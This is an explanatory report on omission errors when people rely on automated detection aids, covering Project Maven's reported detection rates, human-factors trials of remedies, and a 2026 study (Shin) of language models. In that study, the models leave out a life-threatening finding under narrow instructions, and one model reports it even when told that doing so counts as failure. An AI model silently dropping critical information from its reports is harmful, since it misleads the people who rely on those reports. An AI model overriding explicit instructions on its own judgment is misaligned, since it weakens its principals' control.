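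Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, examined cases in which air traffic controllers acted independently of an alert, and others in which they waited for more information after one. Controllers can act without an alert because they see the whole traffic picture on the screen. An analyst with a filtered feed can also wait after an alert, but cannot act before one.

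### Project Maven

Project Maven is the best-known military system of this kind. According to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by the American policy organisation SCSP, the US Department of Defense launched it in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than analysts could process it. SCSP describes the project's core function as finding and labelling objects in images and video. Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War* likewise cites a severe shortage of analysts as the reason for wanting algorithms to search the footage.

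The project has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a software platform that combines many kinds of military information. The Wire China reports that all US military commands now use it. Lawfare notes that it reportedly supported the war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president in the first half of 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits it with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before.

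Public descriptions of Project Maven fit a system that marks images for analysts better than one that filters them, at least for satellite images. In a 2020 exercise described in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps studied satellite images that a program had just scanned. The program proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, and the soldiers agreed before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The online encyclopaedia article *Project Maven* describes a display with yellow boxes around possible targets and blue boxes around friendly forces and places that US forces must not strike.

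An analyst who can open every hour of drone video might still open only the hours in which the program found something, since Maven's original purpose was to relieve people of the need to watch everything. The boxes on a screen therefore do not show how much unboxed imagery anyone examines. Practice may also differ between commands that use the same software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compared the US Army's handling of its Patriot air defence system with the Navy's handling of Aegis, and found that the Army's rules and training leaned towards trusting the machine and the Navy's towards trusting the operator.

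The pace in Iran, a thousand targets in 24 hours or one every 86 seconds, suggests that analysts had little time, but it can't show how long anyone looked at a picture or whether they looked beyond the boxes. Many people share the work, the platform does much more than detect objects, and planners may have chosen many of those targets before the war began.

### Maven's detection rates

The published detection rates come mostly from journalists. A report on Nordot, a news-sharing platform, cites Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, describes a similar drop when the landscape changed. Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.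 The software also had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

The model's 60% hit rate for a bad day is therefore close to what journalists have reported for Maven in ordinary conditions. With unaided analysts at 84%, and the model's other numbers unchanged, a marked feed with Maven's 60% hit rate would yield 77 targets and a filtered feed 57. In snow, they would yield 63.5 and 28.5.

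Even at these rates, the software can help a unit with too much video. Without it, analysts would have to watch about 68% of the stream to match the filtered feed at a 60% hit rate, and about 34% to match it in snow. If they have time to watch only a tenth, they would find more with the software in both cases, provided that the flagged clips fit into that tenth.

That proviso is hard to check because the reported figures do not include false-alarm rates, and a program can reach any hit rate by flagging enough clips. The figures may also measure something other than search. "Identify a tank" could mean naming a vehicle already in the centre of a picture, which is easier than noticing one in an hour of video. The soldiers' 84% may not apply in snow or jungle, where people would probably do worse too.

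The software may also have improved, since developers can retrain it on images from a new theatre. According to the review, a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Collecting and labelling them takes time, so a unit is likely to have its worst detection rates when it first arrives somewhere new, which is also when its analysts know the area least.

How all this affects omission errors among Maven's users is an inference, and some steps in it are better supported than others. Analysts certainly can't find a target in video they never receive. The claim that the software's hit rate falls in unfamiliar landscapes is well supported, though only by press reports. The claim that yellow boxes lead trained analysts to overlook unboxed vehicles rests on experiments with other displays, such as the terrain scenes in which observers missed a nuclear device near a cued tank.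 Those observers worked alone, while a military targeting cell has several people and other sources of intelligence. The halved catch rate on unflagged targets is an assumption, not an estimate for Maven.

Outside researchers will struggle to replace these inferences with measurements. The introduction to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a conversation about Manson's book, says that how well AI performs on the battlefield remains largely hidden from the public. To measure omission errors, the military would have to keep a sample of the imagery that the software left unmarked, have analysts search it without the software, and compare their findings with what the software's users reported at the time.

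### AI models that answer only the question asked

A filter can also miss something because it wasn't set up to look for it. Object detectors like those in Maven's early work search for a fixed list of things. Newer systems can use general AI models that take instructions in ordinary language and could, in principle, report anything they detect. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether they do.

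Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a nodule in the lung and a second finding that could kill the patient, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Shin gave each scenario to two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models with three different instructions. When told to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous finding nearly every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, the OpenAI models mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% and 9% of scenarios and the Anthropic models in 48% and 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the dangerous finding.

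Each scenario serves as its own control, much as in the with-and-without-aid test. Shin counted an omission as caused by the instruction only if the same model reported the finding when asked an open question. Across the nodule work-ups, the models completed the requested task about nine times in ten, so they were not simply failing at everything.

One objection is that a model told to report only the nodule is following instructions when it leaves out other findings. Shin replies that people in the best-known experiments on overlooking the obvious were also following instructions. In one, most radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had added. The reply is reasonable as an analogy, but the nodule work-up is stronger evidence because its instruction did not forbid the models to mention anything else. The reason for the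 omission makes no difference to an analyst who sees only what the model passes on.

In a second experiment, Shin placed a small star or a translucent disc on chest pictures and asked the models either to count the ribs or to describe everything they saw. While counting ribs, the OpenAI models never mentioned the star, and the Anthropic models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of cases. But the set contained only 12 base pictures, of which two were duplicates and two were not X-rays. Shin reports that leaving these out did not change the direction of the results.

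Tests of three larger models showed that the omission is not inevitable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always left out the dangerous finding when given a narrow instruction, but Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of scenarios. Opus 4.8 still reported it in 96% when Shin told it that any such mention would count as a failure.

The evidence has clear limits. Shin worked alone, wrote the scenarios from templates, and used two language models to judge the answers, with only spot checks by hand. The text scenarios stated the dangerous finding in words, so the models did not have to detect it. Several of the seven models were already old when Shin tested them in June 2026. Most of the scenarios concern medicine, and a smaller set, in which omissions were less frequent, concerns driving, so applying the result to military imagery is an inference.

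If it does carry over, a filter's hit rate on the listed targets would be a poor guide to how well it catches anything else in the stream. In the 100-target model, suppose ten of the targets are of a type nobody thought to list, and the program flags none of them. Unaided analysts would find eight of the ten, analysts with a marked feed would find five, and analysts with a filtered feed would find none. The program could still score very well on a test of the other 90.

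Shin also tested a repair in which a second model received the original scenario and the first model's narrow report, and was asked to identify any critical finding the report had left out. The first model had omitted the dangerous finding in all 24 scenarios of this test, and the second model restored every one. It also raised a false alert in three of 24 scenarios that contained no second finding. If that rate held for the 10,000 clips, the second model would add about 1,200 empty clips to the 1,080 that the filter already flags, for a total of about 2,280, which is more than the 2,000 that analysts have time to watch. The second model would also have to receive the original stream, because if it saw only what the filter passes on, it could not find what the filter left out any more than the analyst can.

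## Trials of ways to reduce omission errors

Most researchers who have tried to reduce omission errors have tried to change how people work, through training, supervision or a different display, rather than change the machine by lowering a filter's threshold or adding a second model. Several of their trials also counted commission errors, which were easier to reduce.

### A partner, a warning and a prompt

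Skitka had another 144 students, 48 alone and 96 in pairs, fly four trials in the desktop simulator from the experiment with 80 students. Everyone had the monitoring aid, which gave no message for six events and a wrong directive for another six. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

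The students received one of three kinds of training, and half of them also saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid.

| Training | What students learned | Commission errors, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| Verification | They had to check every directive | 3.31 |
| Automation bias | They had to check every directive, and people tend to miss events an aid does not announce and to follow its wrong directives | 2.59 |

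None of the remedies significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Explaining the errors cut commission errors by about a third, but the instruction to verify, the prompt and having a partner did not reduce them significantly.

The explanation may have helped only with commission errors because a wrong directive gives a student something specific to check at a specific moment. When the aid misses an event, a student who remembers the warning still has to decide when to look while also steering. The prompt was even less likely to reduce omission errors because it appeared only when the aid gave a directive.

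The partner's failure to help is more surprising. Students missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed events at that rate and watched independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. A drop that large would have been obvious with 48 crews of each kind. Skitka had considered that a partner might make people less watchful, citing an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when spotting brief flashes. The multiplication problems also kept the co-pilots busy, and a co-pilot who noticed a gauge in the red had ten seconds to get the pilot to respond.

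The evidence that training doesn't reduce omission errors is weaker. Each kind of training had 32 crews, counting solo students as crews of one, and individual scores varied widely (a standard deviation of 1.81). The 95% margin of error for a difference between two kinds of training would therefore be about 0.9 events. Training that prevented a third of omission errors could easily have gone undetected.

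One of Skitka's figures for omission errors also appears to be wrong. Skitka writes that 51% of participants made at least one omission error and that fewer than 30% made three or more. With an average of 1.85 errors, those percentages would require a standard deviation above 2. The figures are consistent if 51% is the share who made at least two.

NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel trial with professional pilots. All of them flew in two-person crews, so the trial could not show whether a partner helped, but Skitka reports that crews still made automation-related errors. Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues found no effect from either the training or the prompts (*Aircrews and Automation Bias*, 2001), so even the reduction in commission errors among students did not carry over to professionals.

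Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for how well users understand a system. Such standards may prevent other kinds of misuse, but neither of these trials showed that understanding omission errors leads people to make fewer of them.

### Holding people accountable

Accountability has worked better with students. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer automation-related errors. This fits the idea that people miss events because they hand responsibility to the aid, but the accountable students may simply have watched more closely. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance.

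Holding airline pilots accountable did not help in the earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, perhaps because the pilots already felt responsible for the aircraft. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more, and Mosier and colleagues reported the same pattern among students in 1996. But an organisation cannot make people feel accountable just by announcing that it will review their work.

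Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability with automation, the one with students and one by Shah and Bliss. Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017) used a simulated combat search with 52 students and an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Wilkins reports that accountability reduced errors in both studies, but notes that such experiments are short and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

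In both studies, a researcher was also present as an authority figure. Wilkins tested whether accountability works without one present by having 40 people play a simulation game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but the game did not test whether people noticed events an aid had missed.

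These results do not show the downsides of accountability. A person who has to answer for missed targets may take time from other work to search for them, which is useful only if the organisation values finding the targets more than that work.

### Practice with an aid that fails

A warning that an aid can fail may be less persuasive than seeing it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* with 24 people who supervised a simulated process control system. An aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants could check each diagnosis against the system's readings. Some had seen the aid make mistakes during training, while the others had only been warned that it might.

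Participants who had seen the aid make mistakes in practice checked more of the readings before accepting a diagnosis, but still fewer than the task required. The extra checks take time on every fault, including those the aid diagnoses correctly. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to be those who checked least. Practice with failures therefore reduced complacency, but the researchers did not show that it would eliminate commission errors.

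Because every test began with a diagnosis from the aid, the experiment provides little evidence about omission errors. Other evidence suggests that seeing an aid fail might reduce them too. People caught more of an automated system's misses when its reliability varied, and more unexpected targets when cues were sometimes wrong. Students in Dixon's experiment, who saw the right answer after every trial, caught 95% of the failures that a miss-prone aid did not signal. But all of these people kept seeing errors during the test, so the results do not show how long a few failures in training would keep someone watchful.

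Training to reduce omission errors would also need to show trainees what the aid missed. In the Naval Research Laboratory experiment, only about a third of participants noticed the automation's single miss. If an instructor lets an aid miss a mine and doesn't point out the mine afterwards, most trainees may trust the aid more than before.

### Returning to manual monitoring

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had some participants temporarily take over an automated task. Participants steered and managed fuel during three half-hour sessions while an automated routine monitored the engines, and had to catch any failures it missed. In one group, everyone took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose detection had fallen below a set standard did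 so. Control groups kept the automation throughout.

All the groups were poor at catching the routine's failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work caught significantly more failures afterward. This is one of the few remedies shown to reduce the kind of misses that Skitka called omission errors. The trial did not test commission errors, because the routine gave no directives for people to follow.

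The break meant working without the routine for ten minutes of a 90-minute experiment. For a sonar analyst, a similar break might mean searching part of each scan with the circles hidden. Doing so would maintain their searching skills, but they would lose the aid's help on that part of the scan.

Returning the task only to people who need it is harder outside a laboratory. The researchers knew when the routine had failed and whether the participant had noticed, but a navy usually doesn't know which mines its analysts have missed. It could test them by inserting artificial mines into the scans, as airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The artificial mines would have to include some that the aid leaves uncircled, or the test would measure only whether analysts accept correct cues.

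### Graded highlighting

An aid that draws boxes marks only the areas where its confidence that a target is present exceeds a threshold, so a patch just below the threshold looks the same as one with a confidence near zero. Graded highlighting shows the difference by making an area brighter or more colourful as the aid's confidence rises.

*Analog Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Information Can Be More Effective than Binary Marks* (Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe, 2017) compared graded signals with marks that were either present or absent, using non-expert searchers and artificial images. Graded signals generally led to better overall performance, and the advantage was similar whether targets were common or rare. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2017) also found that soft highlighting outperformed boxes, with both artificial and natural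 images.

These gains are in overall performance, and may not all come from targets that boxes would have left unmarked. Graded highlighting should help most with targets that fall just short of the aid's threshold, because the analyst gets a faint cue instead of none. It can't help with a new type of mine that the aid scores as ordinary sea floor. If the display dims low-scoring areas, the mine may become harder to see.

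### Headset cues for missed alerts

*A Study on Improving Attention Redirection in Complex Systems* (Peillard, Cunin and colleagues, 2024) tested headset cues for people too absorbed in one task to notice alerts elsewhere. Eighteen participants handled requests from simulated drones in the middle of a 75-inch touchscreen. Alerts lit up in the corners, and participants had five seconds to press each one. They worked for ten minutes without a cue, ten with a small map that showed which corner was active, and ten with a red line that led to it.

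| | No cue | Map | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts missed | 28.1% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| Average time to deal with an alert | 3.45 s | 2.71 s | 2.51 s |
| Drone requests missed | 18.7% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Both cues more than halved the share of missed alerts, and participants reported less effort and frustration. The cues did not measurably worsen performance on the main task, since the small differences in missed drone requests were not statistically significant.

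But these were not omission errors in Skitka's sense, because the system had signalled every alert. The headset repeated a signal that participants might otherwise have overlooked. It could help in a case like the one at Tower 22, where a drone appeared on the radar and the crew did not assess it, but not if the radar had failed to detect the drone.

The cues were also never wrong or missing, so the trial could not show what happens when people come to depend on them. Peillard and colleagues list over-reliance as a subject for future work. In the headset experiment by Warden and colleagues, people were more likely to follow wrong cues of the most effective kind, and Yeh's group found that headset cues made soldiers less likely to detect uncued threats. A cue that reduces missed alerts may therefore increase omission errors.

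Peillard and colleagues review some earlier methods that instead interrupt the person. One briefly replaced the information an operator was concentrating on with a message. Another covered the display with a translucent red-orange mask for 300 milliseconds. Both improved alarm detection but raised doubts about their effect on the main task. A third method used a flashing red outline to tell people they were spending too long on one task. It had no benefit and worsened performance on some tasks.

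An interruption need not rely on the aid detecting a target. With eye tracking, a display could show analysts which parts of a scan they had not looked at, including parts without circles. That would address omission errors directly, but it could not help an analyst who looks at a mine without recognising it.

### Searching before the cues appear

Cues cannot draw people away from unmarked areas if they search those areas before the cues appear. The possible benefit of delaying cues depends on how immediate cues affect a search. In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 non-experts in two experiments as they looked for targets in noisy images. Some participants had an aid that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the harmless objects.

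When the marks showed where a target might be, they improved people's ability to tell targets from other objects. But people using the marks missed more of the unmarked targets than others who looked for equivalent targets without the aid, and this difference is close to a direct measurement of omission errors. People using the marks also examined a smaller share of the image. When the marks gave information about an object's identity instead of its location, they did not measurably help people, but they also did not significantly reduce detection of unmarked targets.

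Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in Real Life*, made targets rarer, as they are in breast screening, and the loss in detection of unmarked targets grew. There was no such loss with an interactive aid, which shows its assessment of a spot only when the searcher asks. The searcher has to find something suspicious before the aid can influence the decision.

However, such an aid cannot point out a target that the searcher has overlooked. That might matter little to Smith's sonar operators, who seemed to have more trouble recognising mines than finding them. An aid that shows all its marks after an unaided search would be better for an analyst who tends to overlook targets.

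The earlier example of 10,000 clips illustrates the possible benefits and drawbacks of this second arrangement. Suppose analysts first search every clip without the marks and find 80% of the targets, including 80% of those the program will miss. They then review the flagged clips again, after which they have found 95% of the flagged targets.

| Targets found, of 100 | Marks shown from the start | Marks shown after an unaided search |
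|---|---|---|
| Program flags 90 | 90.5 | 93.5 |
| Program flags 60 | 77 | 89 |

With the weaker program, analysts who see the marks only after searching find nine more targets than the 80 they would find alone, because the marks have not discouraged them from searching. This adds about 1,050 to 1,080 viewings to the original 10,000, without the time saving that leads many organisations to buy an aid. Analysts who know the marks are coming may also search less carefully the first time, which would reduce the gain.

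### Error rates and thresholds

Telling people how often an aid errs takes little effort. In the trial by Knocton and colleagues, it kept people's threshold for reporting mines steadier. But there is little evidence that it reduces omission errors, and accurate information could increase them. The students who worked with Skitka's aid thought it missed more events than it did, so correcting that belief would have given them less reason to watch the gauges.

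Lowering the aid's cueing threshold leaves fewer uncued targets, which helps as long as analysts have time to check the added false alarms. But if analysts infer that a more sensitive aid misses very little, they can become more likely to overlook each target it leaves uncued.

### What can work on a filtered feed

Most of these remedies work by getting people to look at something the aid has not flagged, so they need a marked feed. With a filtered feed, a second analyst sees the same selection as the first, and an analyst who is held accountable can only search that selection harder. Analysts who practice with failures learn to distrust missing flags, but they still can't see what the filter removed. Graded highlighting and searching before the marks appear can affect only how analysts judge the clips they receive.

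Explaining commission errors may still help, since analysts with a filtered feed have to reject many false alarms. Returning to manual monitoring could recover some of the targets the filter withholds, but only if the organisation turns it off for a while and gives analysts the raw stream.

An alternative that takes less work is to give analysts a random sample of the unflagged clips. In the 10,000-clip example, a sample of 500 would recover hardly any targets. Analysts would find 0.45 targets on average when the program flags 90 of the 100 targets, and 1.8 when it flags only 60. Over ten batches, however, they would find about 4 or 5 targets in the first case and 18 in the second, a large enough difference to suggest that the program is missing more than it used to. The unit could then lower the threshold or retrain the program.

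The sample adds 500 viewings per batch, nearly half the number of flagged clips. It also works only if analysts search the sampled clips as carefully as the flagged ones. The software should therefore mix the two without showing which are which, because analysts who know a clip was not flagged have good reason to expect it to be empty.
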